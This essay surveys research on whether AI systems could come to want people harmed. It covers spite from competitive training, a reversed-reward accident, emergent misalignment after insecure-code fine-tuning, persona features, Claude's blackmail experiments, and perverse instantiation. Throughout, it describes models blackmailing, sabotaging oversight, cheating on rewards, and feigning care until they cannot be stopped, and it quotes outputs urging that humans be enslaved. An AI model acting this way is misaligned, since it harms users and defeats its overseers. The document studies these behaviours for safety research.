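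Spite could make threats believable. Suppose a rival can take 5 points from an agent, and the agent can then retaliate, losing 1 more point itself and making the rival lose 6. An agent that cares only about its own score gains nothing by retaliating, and a rival that knows this will take the points. But if *s* is above one sixth, the agent would rather retaliate. The rival would then lose 6 points to gain 5, so it leaves the agent alone. The spiteful agent keeps its points without having to retaliate, so training that rewards high scores would favour it. This works only if the rival can tell that the agent is spiteful. Macé and colleagues cite theoretical work in which selection does not favour such preferences when nobody can observe them.

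An AI could also copy spite from people. If it learns from the behaviour of someone who often retaliates for no benefit, it could predict that person well by wanting revenge itself. Macé and colleagues add that negotiators often overestimate how far their interests conflict with the other side's, so even people who aren't spiteful can give an AI examples that look like spite.

The last mechanism is a failure of generalisation, in which an AI learns something useful in training and applies it in situations where it is harmful. Many religions have taught that sinners will suffer eternal torment, which is hard to explain as protection from a particular sinner. Macé and colleagues cite such beliefs to warn that we may not be able to predict how far a motive will go from the pressures that produced it.

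These are hypotheses about AI systems, although people and evolutionary models provide some precedents. The evidence is mixed on whether bad behaviour learned in training generalises. In the Anthropic experiment that Amodei describes, a model that learned to cheat became destructive in other ways. But *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* reports "basically no misalignment beyond reward hacking" after reinforcement learning taught a model to cheat, so a model can learn one bad behaviour without developing others.

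### From punishing to wanting to punish

Suppose the rival in the retaliation example comes back many times. By retaliating once, the agent loses 1 point but could save 5 in every later round, so even an agent with no spite has reason to retaliate. Training rewards the retaliation whatever the motive. An agent might learn to work out each time whether punishment will gain more points than it loses, or it might come to want wrongdoers to suffer. Macé and colleagues suggest that training could favour the wish for suffering because it is simpler.

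Training may also fail to correct punishments that are far too harsh. If all the agents in a group threaten to punish any cheat forever, and the threat works, nobody cheats, so no agent ever carries out the threat or loses points by doing so. The excessive punishment could first appear after training, when someone breaks a rule by mistake.

The two motives lead to different behaviour in the final round, when retaliating still loses the agent 1 point but can no longer save it any. An agent that punishes only as a deterrent should stop, while a vengeful agent should carry on. By this test, many people are vengeful. According to a review that Macé and colleagues quote, people in economic games take revenge on partners they know they will never meet again. When people decide how severe a punishment should be, they also give more weight to whether it matches the offence than to whether it prevents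 another one.

The test is less reliable for language models, which may not treat the final round differently. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) had small Qwen 2.5 models play a game in which each player decides how much to pay into a shared pot. Self-interested players should stop contributing in a known last round, but the models' choices did not depend on which round it was. If such a model punished someone in the last round, it might only be repeating what it did in earlier rounds.

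A habit of retaliating and a wish to harm should produce different behavior in unfamiliar situations. Taylor, in *Measurement Research Agenda*, counts an outcome as a system's preference only if the system chooses actions it believes will bring that outcome about, and does so across a wide range of contexts, including ones outside its training. If the usual way of retaliating were no longer available, an agent that wanted the rival to suffer would look for another, while an agent with only a habit would not.

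### What multi-agent training has produced

Some of the best recent evidence comes from simulated markets. In *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, Tran and Yu (2026) used reinforcement learning to train small language models to set prices in competition with one other firm. They then copied the market, forced one firm to cut its price in the copy, and compared how the other firm responded in the two markets.

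When the training rival kept undercutting it, the model learned to copy the rival's last price. In four of nine runs, this made undercutting unprofitable between two copies of the trained model. The model also copied price increases, so it seems to have learned a rule about prices rather than a wish to harm, even though copying a price cut looks like punishment.

A costly price war would have deterred the rival and earned the model more. No language model learned to wage one on its own, because the models hardly ever tried it. In each of the nine runs, the model started a price war in only 5 to 23 of its roughly 40,000 responses to undercutting. When Tran and Yu replaced one response in ten with a price war, the model learned the tactic in all four runs. In three of them, it used the tactic only in situations like those where they had forced it.

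These results are evidence against the idea that competition readily turns punishment into a general motive. But the models were tiny, and simpler learning programs that tried every price and had 30 times as much experience discovered the war in 49 of 50 runs. Larger models that explore more might discover it too.

Other training experiments have produced selfishness. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) finds that standard reinforcement learning with several agents makes language models opportunistic enough to exploit more advanced models. An exploiter harms others because it gains from the harm, so the harm is a means.

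Selection can also change traits that nobody meant to change. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026), the agents had no reward function, feedback or explanation of how payment worked, yet under one payment rule the population drifted towards using less text and giving less accurate answers. Spite could spread in the same way if it tended to accompany a trait that selection favoured, but the experiment didn't find that.

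The closest match to the choice between A and B is *neuralFOMO* (Ramamoorthy, Dhorajiya and colleagues, 2025), which tested eight existing models without further training. Each model allocated points to itself and another model. In one set of options, the model and its opponent would get 5 and 7, 4 and 1, 2 and −2, or −1 and −6 respectively. By the formula, an agent needs an *s* above two thirds to choose either of the last two. Llama-4-Maverick moved towards options that imposed large penalties on the other model, even when this lowered its own score. In another set, Qwen-3-30B gave up 4 points to reduce its opponent's score. Mistral-Small was consistently cooperative, while Grok-3-mini prioritised its own total.

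The prompts presented the game as a competitive evaluation and showed each model whether it was ahead or behind, so the models may have been trying to win. To test this, one would have to remove the competition and see whether they still paid to harm each other.

An agent's written reasoning sometimes makes its motive clearer. In *Why Are We Moral?* (2025), researchers told language-model agents to care about their own survival and reproduction. One agent attacked another of its own type without provocation. It had reasoned that agents of its type would compete with it to reproduce, so the harm was a means, though the attack alone might look like group spite.

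A model can also cause harm while trying, and failing, to benefit itself. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) label a broken promise "sabotaging" if it benefits neither the model nor the group. In one game, everyone suffers a large loss unless somebody volunteers. A model that promises to volunteer and then backs out may only want to save itself the trouble, hoping that someone else will do it. The researchers still count this as sabotage if nobody else has promised to volunteer.

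The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025) describes a more direct test, still unpublished, of whether reinforcement learning in constant-sum games, where one player's gain is another's loss, makes models spiteful in other settings. Until someone publishes results from such a test, the claim that competitive training produces spite in language models is a conjecture.

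### When the reward has the wrong sign

A programming mistake could also train an AI towards what people dislike. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) reports that this happened at OpenAI. Researchers were using human ratings to train a language model to continue passages of text, and a change to their code reversed the sign of the reward. Normally, this would also have rewarded the model for drifting away from natural language, and it would have produced gibberish. But the same bug also flipped the sign of the penalty for drifting, so drifting was still penalised and the model continued to write fluently while seeking low ratings.

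The raters were instructed to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text. The model soon wrote only sexually explicit text, even when the opening was innocent. The researchers were asleep and discovered the problem only after training had finished.

The accident shows that reversing a reward can produce competent bad behaviour, but it doesn't show that the model wanted to upset anyone. The effect of reversing a reward depends on what the reward measured. If it measured whether code worked, the model would learn to write broken code. To get something like a wish to harm people, developers would have to reverse a signal that tracked people's welfare fairly well.

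Many developers now use reward models, AI systems that score answers in place of human raters. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) reports that 1,000 harmful comparisons between answers, all from one subject area, were enough to reverse a leading reward model's preferences in seven other areas. The researchers did this deliberately, but the result suggests that a small amount of bad data could reverse the signal used to train a much larger system.

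Ordinary labelling errors are less worrying. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, describe flipped preferences as ubiquitous in human feedback. But if a tenth of the labels are wrong at random, the correct ones still outnumber them by nine to one, so the training signal is weaker but still favours the behaviour people prefer.

Developers testing a large modern system would probably catch a complete reversal of the reward. The model would get more reward for behaving badly in the open, so anyone who reads its answers should notice. A reversal that affected only a rare kind of request would be easier to miss. The model could also acquire a hostile goal during the faulty stage and learn to hide it after developers corrected the reward, but the goal would have to last through the rest of training.

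### Do early motives last?

Macé and colleagues consider two possibilities. An AI's early motives might settle into a lasting goal, and the AI would then behave well in training only to protect that goal. Or its early history might hardly matter, because later training would lead to much the same goals wherever the AI started. A brief accident is much more dangerous in the first case.

Experiments with simple agents show that early goals can persist. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to reach an object of a particular shape and colour in a maze, then retrained most of them to seek a different one. The retrained agents still valued features of the first object, even when those features were irrelevant to the new goal. If the two objects shared a feature, the agents also learned less about the new features. But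 preferences for crosses and colours in a maze are very different from hostility in a language model.

*Alignment by Socialization* (2026) models mathematically how dispositions persist in an ideal learner. Reversing a disposition formed by *n* observations takes about *n* contrary ones, but the median time until the learner first acts against it grows only with the square root of *n*, and is about 118 decisions when *n* = 10,000. If the same mathematics applied to a hostile disposition, a few good actions would be poor evidence that later training had removed it. The paper proposes an experiment to test whether language models follow this pattern.

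Whether a value persists in a language model may depend on what the model is later trained to do. *Helpfulness Hurts* (2026) reports that compassion for animals, instilled partway through a model's training, survived later training in coding but weakened considerably under training in helpfulness. The result comes from a single, fairly small model. If hostility behaved the same way, training on coding tasks might leave it intact, and to weaken it developers would need training that affected how the model treated people.

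## What do experiments with hostile language models show?

Researchers have made several language models hostile by training them on data that has nothing to do with hating people, the first time by accident. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, trained OpenAI's GPT-4o to write code with security flaws, and it began to say that AI should enslave humans. They named such broad effects of narrow training emergent misalignment. If training can give a language model a wish to harm people, these models are an obvious place to look for one.

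### From insecure code to enslaving humans

The training data consisted of 6,000 examples in which a user asked for help with code and the assistant replied with code that contained a security flaw, without mentioning it. GPT-4o rarely wrote insecure code before this training, but afterwards it did so more than 80% of the time.

The researchers then asked the trained model eight open questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, and had another AI model score the answers for harm. The trained model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o never did. When asked for philosophical thoughts about AI, it wrote that AIs are superior and should rule the world. It advised a user who was fed up with her husband to consider a hitman, and suggested that a bored user look for expired medicines that could make them woozy.

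The effect was nearly absent in weaker models but reached about 50% in the more recent GPT-4.1. Other teams produced it with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless tips for extreme sports.

Betley and colleagues even produced misalignment by training a model on lists of numbers. They told one model to be evil and had it continue number sequences, so it often used numbers such as 666 and 911. They then trained GPT-4o on the sequences without showing it the instruction. GPT-4o gave misaligned answers, mostly to questions in the same format as the training data.

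The hostility doesn't depend on the training that turns a language model into a polite assistant, since a model without that training also became misaligned. But this model answered every question with code, so the researchers had to present their questions as part of a web application. One answer was a line of code that displayed "join my cult", which could count as either insecure code or emergent misalignment.

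### What if the user asks for insecure code?

Betley and colleagues trained other models for comparison. Models trained to write secure code did not become hostile, so training on code was not enough to cause the effect. Models trained to comply with harmful requests did not become hostile either. The insecure-code models, by contrast, usually still refused openly harmful requests but gave harmful answers to innocent questions.

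The most informative comparison used the same insecure code, but the user had asked for security flaws, for example for educational purposes. The model still learned to write insecure code, but its answers to the eight questions did not become misaligned. The researchers therefore suspect that the apparent intent behind the code matters more than the code itself. Hiding a flaw in a stranger's program probably shows an intent to harm, whereas supplying a flawed example on request is helpful.

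A later experiment weakens this result, because the legitimate reason limited the hostility to certain prompts but did not remove it. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found in *Conditional misalignment* that GPT-4.1 did become misaligned after training on the requested code, but showed it only when a question resembled the training requests, for instance by mentioning an educational purpose.

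### A villain learned from text

The leading explanation is that bad training brings out a malicious character the model already knew how to play. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) describe the general idea in *The Persona Selection Model*, and they and others at Anthropic use it to predict how their models will behave. Like Amodei, they think a model learns many personas from text and later training selects among them. Developers train the model to play a helpful assistant, and every training example is evidence about the assistant's character. An assistant that secretly puts flaws in people's code is more likely to be malicious or sarcastic, so a model trained on such examples plays it that way in other conversations too.

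The same process can have strange effects without any malice. In one experiment, a model that learned to use old-fashioned names for birds also said that the United States had 38 states, as if the assistant lived in the nineteenth century. Marks and colleagues compare the requested code to a school play. A child who wins praise for bullying learns to bully, but a child who wins praise for playing a bully on stage learns to act. (Developers now use a similar change of wording as a safeguard, called inoculation prompting.)

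In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI found traces of such characters inside GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into patterns called features, many of which correspond to recognisable concepts. Out of 2.1 million features, they picked the 1,000 that became most active after training on bad code or bad advice, then strengthened or weakened these to see which changed the model's behaviour.

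The feature with the strongest effect normally responded to quotations from morally questionable characters, so the researchers called it the "toxic persona" feature. Strengthening it in the original GPT-4o made the model answer like a comically evil character, and weakening it in the misaligned models improved their behavior. Several of the other strongest features were related to sarcasm and satire, so some of the apparent malice may be closer to parody. In a related experiment, a reasoning model rewarded for bad answers sometimes wrote in its reasoning that it was playing a "bad boy" or "AntiGPT".

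Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, searched a million web documents for the texts that best matched similar features in four other models, and found recurring stories about villains and domination. Strengthening a single feature could raise misalignment to 62%. Harmful training also weakened features related to safety and being an assistant, so a misaligned model may have lost a good character as well as gained a bad one.

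Training could also create a wish to harm through the persona a model learns. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Model Persona Research Agenda*, the traits in a persona tend to occur together in the training text. If developers accidentally reward one trait, such as cheating, they may also get unrewarded ones, including sadism or spite. The group studies this because it would prefer a misaligned AI to be indifferent to people rather than malicious, since a malicious one might create suffering deliberately.

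Marks and colleagues also worry about resentment. People usually object to forced, unpaid work, so a model playing a humanlike assistant might expect that assistant to object too, and to sabotage its developer in revenge. Such sabotage would be close to the vengeful kind of spite. They expect dangerous behaviour to come from familiar traits such as paranoia and megalomania, much like several of the examples on Amodei's list.

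### Why doesn't the model learn only the narrow task?

A model could in principle learn to write insecure code and remain friendly in every other way. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2026 conference paper in which Soligo, Turner and colleagues argue that broad misalignment is easier to induce than narrow misalignment. The persona explanation suggests this is because making the assistant malicious may require only a small change to a character the model has already learned, while making it malicious only about code also requires a rule that limits the malice to code.

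One of OpenAI's experiments supports this. Wang and colleagues trained a reasoning model using only a score that rose when its answers were wrong, without giving it examples of bad answers. A score contains far less information than a written example, but the model still became broadly misaligned. They take this as a sign that the training drew on something already present in the model.

In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) looked for the narrow solution by varying how quickly a model learned during training. They found no strong cases in which the model learned the bad task equally well but behaved better elsewhere.

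However, models readily learn to limit misalignment to a particular context if the training data is harmful only in that context. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, a fifth of which were for fish dishes. Every fish dish contained a poisonous ingredient, and every other dish was safe. The model then gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions. But when a user said they were bored on a fishing trip, rather than a road trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned. Broad misalignment therefore seems to be the default only when nothing in the training data contradicts it.

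### Is it really one villain?

Li and colleagues found that after bad training, language models tended to give less evil answers to questions that were less similar to the training data. They used 822 questions that people had asked chatbots and that a malicious assistant could answer harmfully. Before the bad training, they used the model's internal activity to measure each question's distance from the training data. The correlation between this distance and how evil the answers were after training averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and training data, where −1 would mean that evil always fell as distance rose. If bad training turned the assistant into a villain, we might instead expect it to be villainous about everything.

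Li and colleagues then compared four models after insecure-code training with the same models under an instruction to act evil. The instruction produced an average correlation of only −0.08, so they conclude that emergent misalignment is not a switch to a general evil persona. But the models differed widely. For Olmo, the correlation was about −0.65 after the training and −0.66 under the instruction, so both produced much the same pattern. For Gemma, the instruction produced the opposite pattern, with a correlation of +0.69. The evidence against the persona explanation is therefore weaker than the average suggests.

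Another possibility is that bad training damages the model's general ability to play characters. Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, had GPT-4o answer a moral questionnaire as 100 different characters, on a scale from 0 to 5. The original model chose 0 or 5 for 19% of its answers. After training on insecure code it did so for 73%, compared with 48% after training on secure code. The insecure-code model was also less consistent when each character answered every question ten times. Its highest and lowest answers were at least four points apart in 109 of the 3,000 combinations of character and question, compared with two after secure-code training and none for the original model.

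Misaligned models also differ in whether they identify themselves as misaligned. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) trained copies of a Qwen model on six kinds of bad data. They showed each copy descriptions of an aligned and a misaligned AI and asked which it resembled more. They also measured how often each copy gave harmful answers by asking it 350 questions, ten times each.

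| Training data | How often it chose the misaligned description | Questions with at least one harmful answer in ten |
|---|---|---|
| Bad financial, medical or extreme sports advice | 96–100% | 87–93% |
| Insecure code | 0% | 65% |
| Bad security advice | 0% | 97% |
| Bad legal advice | 0% | 92% |

The insecure-code model also had to pick out its own answer from a pair. It was right 97% of the time when its answer was harmless, but only 14% of the time when its answer was very harmful.

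A malicious persona might deny being malicious, so these denials don't rule one out. But the model trained on bad medical advice was just as harmful and readily described itself as misaligned. Different kinds of bad data seem to produce different personas, or only some of a persona's traits. The results also mean developers can't find hostile models simply by asking them.

### Do stories about evil AI make AI worse?

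If models learn to act like villains from the text they are trained on, writing about dangerous AI could make AI more dangerous. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested this by comparing four models that differed mainly in what their training text said about AI. One was trained on ordinary web text, and another on the same text with most discussion of AI removed, including stories about characters such as HAL 9000. The other two were trained on the ordinary text plus millions of artificial documents, which made up about 1% of the total. These documents described AIs behaving badly for one model and behaving well for the other.

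The researchers then presented situations in which an AI assistant could take an aligned or a misaligned action. Some resembled the situations in the artificial documents. To see whether the effect would spread, they took others from textbooks and wrote no documents about them.

| Training text | Misaligned choices in situations like those in the documents | Misaligned choices in textbook situations |
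|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

Removing ordinary discussion of AI reduced misaligned choices, so that discussion did make the models worse. But adding more documents about bad AIs had only a small effect, which did not extend to the textbook situations. The documents about good AIs had a larger effect, even in those situations.

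The results after assistant training are harder to interpret. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model that had read only ordinary text still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model that had read about good AIs. The model that had read extra documents about bad AIs behaved better than the one that had read only ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for later training to target. But some versions that received the bad documents only late in training still behaved worse.

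The models were small and chose between two written options. The misaligned options were things like avoiding shutdown or acquiring resources, and a model that harmed people to achieve these would be using harm as a means. The experiment therefore shows that text about AI can influence whether a model chooses power, but gives little evidence about whether such text can make a model want people to suffer.

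In May 2026, Anthropic reached a similar conclusion about its blackmail experiments. Kutasov and colleagues had also considered whether Claude 4's training accidentally encouraged blackmail, but they now mostly blame gaps in its safety training. That training consisted almost entirely of conversations, so it didn't teach the model how to behave when it could use tools such as email. Instead, the model acted like an AI in a dramatic story, drawing on expectations it had most likely learned from science fiction. Further training on documents about Claude's intended values and on stories about admirable AIs reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

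Leistner (2026) reported this for Euronews in *Anthropic says ‘evil AI’ stories were responsible for Claude’s blackmail attempts*, a headline more definite than the evidence. Anthropic's researchers added stories about good AIs but did not remove those about evil ones, so they showed that adding such stories can improve a model's behaviour, but not which texts had caused the blackmail. They also aren't sure what made the stories effective. Many were about an AI setting healthy boundaries or staying calm in difficult conversations, but the researchers think any stories about kind and ethical AIs might have worked.

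### Do hostile models want to harm people?

A model can state a goal that it doesn't have. Marks and colleagues describe a test in which someone wrote the first sentence of Claude Opus 4's reasoning, about being careful not to reveal its secret goal. The model then wrote that the goal was to make paperclips. Its training is unlikely to have given it that goal, but paperclips are a standard example in writing about AI takeover. A model that writes that AI should enslave humans may likewise be predicting what an evil AI would write.

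To find out whether a model's hostile words reflect a goal, we can check whether it acts on its hostility, whether it will sacrifice other goals to do harm, and whether the hostility persists across contexts.

There is some evidence of misaligned actions as well as misaligned answers. Betley and colleagues report that the insecure-code models were more willing to deceive and did markedly worse on Machiavelli, a test of how often a model breaks ethical norms when making social decisions. Wang and colleagues found that models that had learned to cheat on coding problems became more likely to sabotage oversight, even though they gave no misaligned answers in the main test. But neither result shows that the models wanted anyone to suffer, and the same is true of the cheating Claude model that Amodei describes.

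The insecure-code models usually refused to help users who openly planned to hurt someone. This is evidence against the models wanting people to suffer, since an AI with that wish would be expected to help. They could have kept an old habit of refusing while gaining a new wish to harm, though that would be an odd combination. Betley and colleagues call the harmful behaviour "non-goal-directed".

*AM-Bench* (2026) tested ordinary models instead, running ten leading ones as agents, and found average misalignment of 33.1% for DeepSeek-R1 and 36.3% for Grok 4.20. With no threat and no opportunity, misalignment was close to zero, as we would expect if the models did harm as a means. A model that wanted the harm itself would still need an opportunity, but it wouldn't need a threat. In the control version of the blackmail experiment, for instance, it might expose Kyle's affair even with nothing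 to gain.

It would be stronger evidence if a model gave something up to cause harm, because it loses nothing by writing that humans should be slaves. Researchers could offer a misaligned model 10 points for good medical advice and 8 for advice that would injure the patient, then vary the difference to see how many points it would give up. This would only work if points influenced its choices. In the neuralFOMO experiments, some ordinary models sacrificed points to hurt an opponent, but they may have been trying to win.

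Marks and colleagues describe another way to detect a model's preference without asking about it. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a text in which a coin flip would decide between a task it liked, working out the odds of a dice roll, and one it disliked, planning how to poison a city's water. The model then completed the sentence announcing the result. It wrote "heads", which meant the dice task, 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across many versions of this test, the model from which Anthropic had trained Sonnet 4.5 usually gave both results about equal probability. If an emergently misaligned model really wanted to harm people, we might expect it to favour the result that led to the poisoning task.

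The hostility varies with context. Dubiński and colleagues trained models on a mix of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. Even when nine tenths of the data was insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to less than 0.4% of the standard questions. But when they told it to fill in a template that looked like code, the rate rose to 25%. Some models still became hostile when given such prompts after further training on 10,000 good conversations.

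Wang and colleagues found that training a model on about 120 examples of secure code almost eliminated its misaligned answers, but similar training may only hide the problem from standard tests. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also found at first that a few good examples erased the misalignment, but differences in answer length explained most of this effect. After correcting for length, the researchers could repeatedly make the models misaligned and then aligned again.

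Prompts that resemble the training data trigger the hostile answers, so a learned association between certain prompts and a hostile way of answering explains the pattern better than a hidden plan does. An AI that was hiding a wish to harm people would also behave well most of the time, but it would choose when to act according to whether it could succeed, and a mention of fishing has no bearing on that. A learned association could still do harm without any lasting wish behind it. For example, if prompts that look like code trigger hostile answers, a model that a company used for programming would receive such prompts all day.

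## Where do distorted goals about people belong?

An AI could care a great deal about people and still ruin their lives if what it cared about was not quite their welfare. Such a distorted goal differs from hostility because the AI doesn't want anyone to suffer, and from indifference because what happens to people matters to it.

### Wishes with unwanted results

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom calls it "perverse instantiation" when an AI achieves its goal in a way that violates the intentions of the people who set it. The philosopher John Danaher explains the main examples for IEET, a think tank on emerging technologies. Programmers tell an AI to make people smile, expecting it to tell jokes, and it paralyses everyone's facial muscles into a permanent grin. If they forbid it to interfere with the muscles, it stimulates the part of the brain that controls them. If they ask it to make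 people happy instead, it implants electrodes in their pleasure centres.

Bostrom accepts that a superintelligence "may indeed understand that this is not what we meant", but its goal is to make us happy, not to do what the programmers meant. It would try to find out what they meant only so that it could pretend to care until they could no longer stop it.

Aliman and Kester (2019), in *Augmented Utilitarianism for AGI Safety*, discuss two further examples from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. An AI that has to make all people happy might lobotomise everyone, or kill everyone, since no unhappy people would then be left. Aliman and Kester blame some of these failures on a crude measure of well-being. Psychologists have measures that include relationships, meaning and achievement, and a lobotomised person would score badly on them. But a better measure would not stop an AI from killing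 everyone, or from secretly killing people until the few who remained, unaware of the killings, all flourished.

Some critics reject the assumption in these examples that programmers write down a goal and the AI takes it literally. Developers of language models mostly train them on examples and ratings instead, but this training can go wrong in a similar way. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) points out that existing methods treat people's preferences as fixed, although those preferences change. It argues that common methods can therefore reward a system for influencing what people want. Such a system could score well by satisfying people's existing preferences or by giving them preferences that are easier to satisfy.

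### People altered, kept or replaced

In *Won’t AIs care at least a little about humans?*, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI that wants "free people getting what they want" and describe many ways this could go wrong. The AI might separate people so that they can't kill each other, then grant them wishes that all but the most cautious would use in ways that ruin their minds or lives. It might satisfy their desire for revenge as readily as their desire for love. Or it might let humanity change, but steer the changes towards its own strange tastes. These are illustrations, not predictions, because Yudkowsky and Soares don't expect an AI to get even this close to what people want.

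Another of their examples is an AI that governs people by the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years. *The moral blind spot in AI governance* raises a similar worry about AIs that work as intended, since aligning them with today's values could lock in today's moral errors. An AI that does what its developers intended would not be misaligned in the sense used here, though its effect on people might be the same.

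Yudkowsky and Soares also think an AI that wanted to preserve people would probably want to edit them, perhaps into people who approve of everything it does.

Other AIs might keep people as they are but control how they live. In 1970 Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, said of computers that had taken control, "If we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets". Another page of the online supplement, *Will AI treat us as its “parents”?*, suggests that an AI with a distorted sense of duty to its creators might keep them alive against their will, or prevent them from reproducing and make the last generation modestly comfortable. *Won’t AI find us fascinating or historically important?* suggests that an AI that valued people as historical relics might preserve their brains, or just a digital record of how their atoms were arranged, rather than keep them alive.

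It is debatable whether a contented pet has been harmed. Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, argues that people are unfree whenever something more powerful can interfere in their choices as it pleases, even if it never does. On this view, the harm comes from the AI's power, so even an AI with excellent goals would cause it. Jones (2026), in the public lecture *Will You Be AI's Pet?*, worries that people could drift into dependence through comfort and convenience, as wolves became dogs by staying near the campfire. That could happen without any AI having the goal of keeping people as pets.

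Finally, an AI might replace people with something that fits its goal better. *Extinction Risks from AI* (2024) gives the example of an AI that is supposed to maximise the number of smiling humans but instead fills the solar system with microscopic pictures of them.

### What the two tests show

The tests are whether the AI would achieve its goals less well if people were unharmed, and whether it would still want the harm if that harm achieved nothing else. They give very different results in these cases.

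| What the AI does | What it wants | Harm to people | Result of the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paralyses their faces | Smiles | Paralysis | A means, because the paralysis produces the smiles |
| Implants electrodes | Pleasure | Loss of everything else in their lives | A by-product, because the AI would be just as satisfied if people felt the same pleasure and also led full lives |
| Rewires their brains | Approval of everything | Loss of their own judgement | Unclear |
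| Keeps them as pets | Safe, healthy people | Loss of freedom | A means, if confining them keeps them safe |
| Replaces them with copies | The copies | Death | A means if it uses their bodies, a by-product if they starve while it builds the copies |

The rewired people are the hardest case. If they kept their own judgement, some would disapprove of the AI and its goal would be less fully met, so the harm is an end or a means rather than a by-product. It is an end if the AI would want them to lose their judgement even if this brought nothing else. But losing the ability to disapprove and approving of everything are the same change. The AI wants that change for its own sake if we describe it as universal approval, but has no interest in it if we describe it as a loss of judgement. This resembles the problem of closeness, in which the answer depends on where we draw the line between the harm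 and its effects.

The tests oddly separate the smiles from the pleasure, even though a small change in its instructions could move an AI from one goal to the other. In these cases, the goal is about people, but it is not to harm them. The computing plant on the island would run just as well if nobody had ever lived there, whereas an AI whose goal is for people to smile could not achieve it without them.

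### Why the harm grows with the AI's power

In each case, the AI maximises some measure of people that only partly matches their welfare. Suppose an AI maximises the time people spend smiling, and that jokes make a person smile for one hour a day, a sedating drug for eight hours and paralysis for 24. If the AI can only tell jokes, it does people good. Once it can also supply the drug, it sedates them, and once it can operate on them, it paralyses them. Each new ability raises its score and makes people's lives worse, although its goal stays the same.

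*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes a similar case with an AI programmer. Its developers want it to write useful software, but its actual goal is to get people to click "merge", the button that accepts its code. At first, the best way to get clicks is to write useful code, so nobody can tell the two goals apart. A commenter on *But why would the AI kill us?* expects the same of an AI that cares about "something about humans". Pursuing that goal might keep people alive and well while the AI is not very intelligent, but not later.

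Yudkowsky thinks even a small error could be disastrous. In a passage that Danaher quotes, he compares it to getting one of the ten digits of his phone number wrong, which doesn't reach someone 90% similar to him. The supplement imagines an AI that has every human value except a liking for novelty, and so makes people repeat the same "best" day for ever.

Yudkowsky and Soares don't find that example plausible, because engineers skilled enough to get every other value right could probably also stop the AI from acting before they had finished. They consider it much more important for an AI to let people correct its mistakes than to have exactly the right values from the start. The harm in these cases therefore depends on the AI's power to prevent correction as well as on the error in its values. If people could still retrain the AI after its first operation, they could correct its bad measure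 of happiness.

### Three ways to classify them

A fourth version of the island example, (d), helps to compare the options. In this version, the heat is harmless and there is no switch, but the AI also values the residents' smiles, at 300 units if they never stop smiling. Left alone, they smile a tenth of the time, which is worth 30 units. The AI gives up the other 270 by leaving their faces alone.

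| Case | What the AI loses if a ship takes the residents to safety | Would it accept a free, harmless way to get what it wants? |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Waste heat | Nothing | Yes, such as free shielding |
| (b) Off switch | Nothing | Yes, such as removing the switch |
| (c) Wish to harm | 300 units | No harmless way exists |
| (d) Constant smiles | 270 units | Yes, such as a harmless treatment that keeps people smiling |

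One option is to call (d) terminal harm, because the AI wants, as an end in itself, a condition that is in fact terrible for people. It also has a reason to stop them from leaving, as in (c). But this label puts the AI in the same category as AM, the torturer in Ellison's story, even though AM would reject any substitute that didn't hurt and the AI in (d) would be satisfied with one.

Calling the harm incidental captures this difference, because the residents' misery adds nothing to the AI's score. However, it also suggests that people would be safe if they got out of the way. They could escape waste heat by leaving the island, but an AI whose goal was to make them smile might bring them back, keep them alive and create more people.

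(The paralysis is also a means, and forced labour would give the same answers as (d) in both columns. But an AI would release its workers once a machine did the job better, and a machine can't take a person's place in a goal about people, unless the AI counts the machine as a person.)

The remaining option is to treat distorted goals about people as a fourth kind. This gives the two most useful predictions, that the AI will not leave people alone and that it would accept a harmless alternative. *Malignant AI failure mode* explains that Bostrom also lists perverse instantiation separately from "infrastructure profusion", in which an AI turns much of the universe into equipment for some other goal. Danaher, though, treats infrastructure profusion as a special form of perverse instantiation.

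A fourth kind has two disadvantages. The first is that it has no sharp boundary. A series of stories in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, summarised in Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, illustrates this with Mink, a chatbot trained to keep users engaged. In the simplest story, Mink becomes superintelligent, puts people in cages and makes them chat with it all day and express delight. In the next, it prefers synthetic chat partners, so it kills everyone and builds those instead. In a third, strange strings of text please it more than real conversation does. The caged people are victims of a distorted goal about people, but by the third story Mink's goal is no more about people than a goal about paperclips would be, and it is hard to say exactly where that changed.

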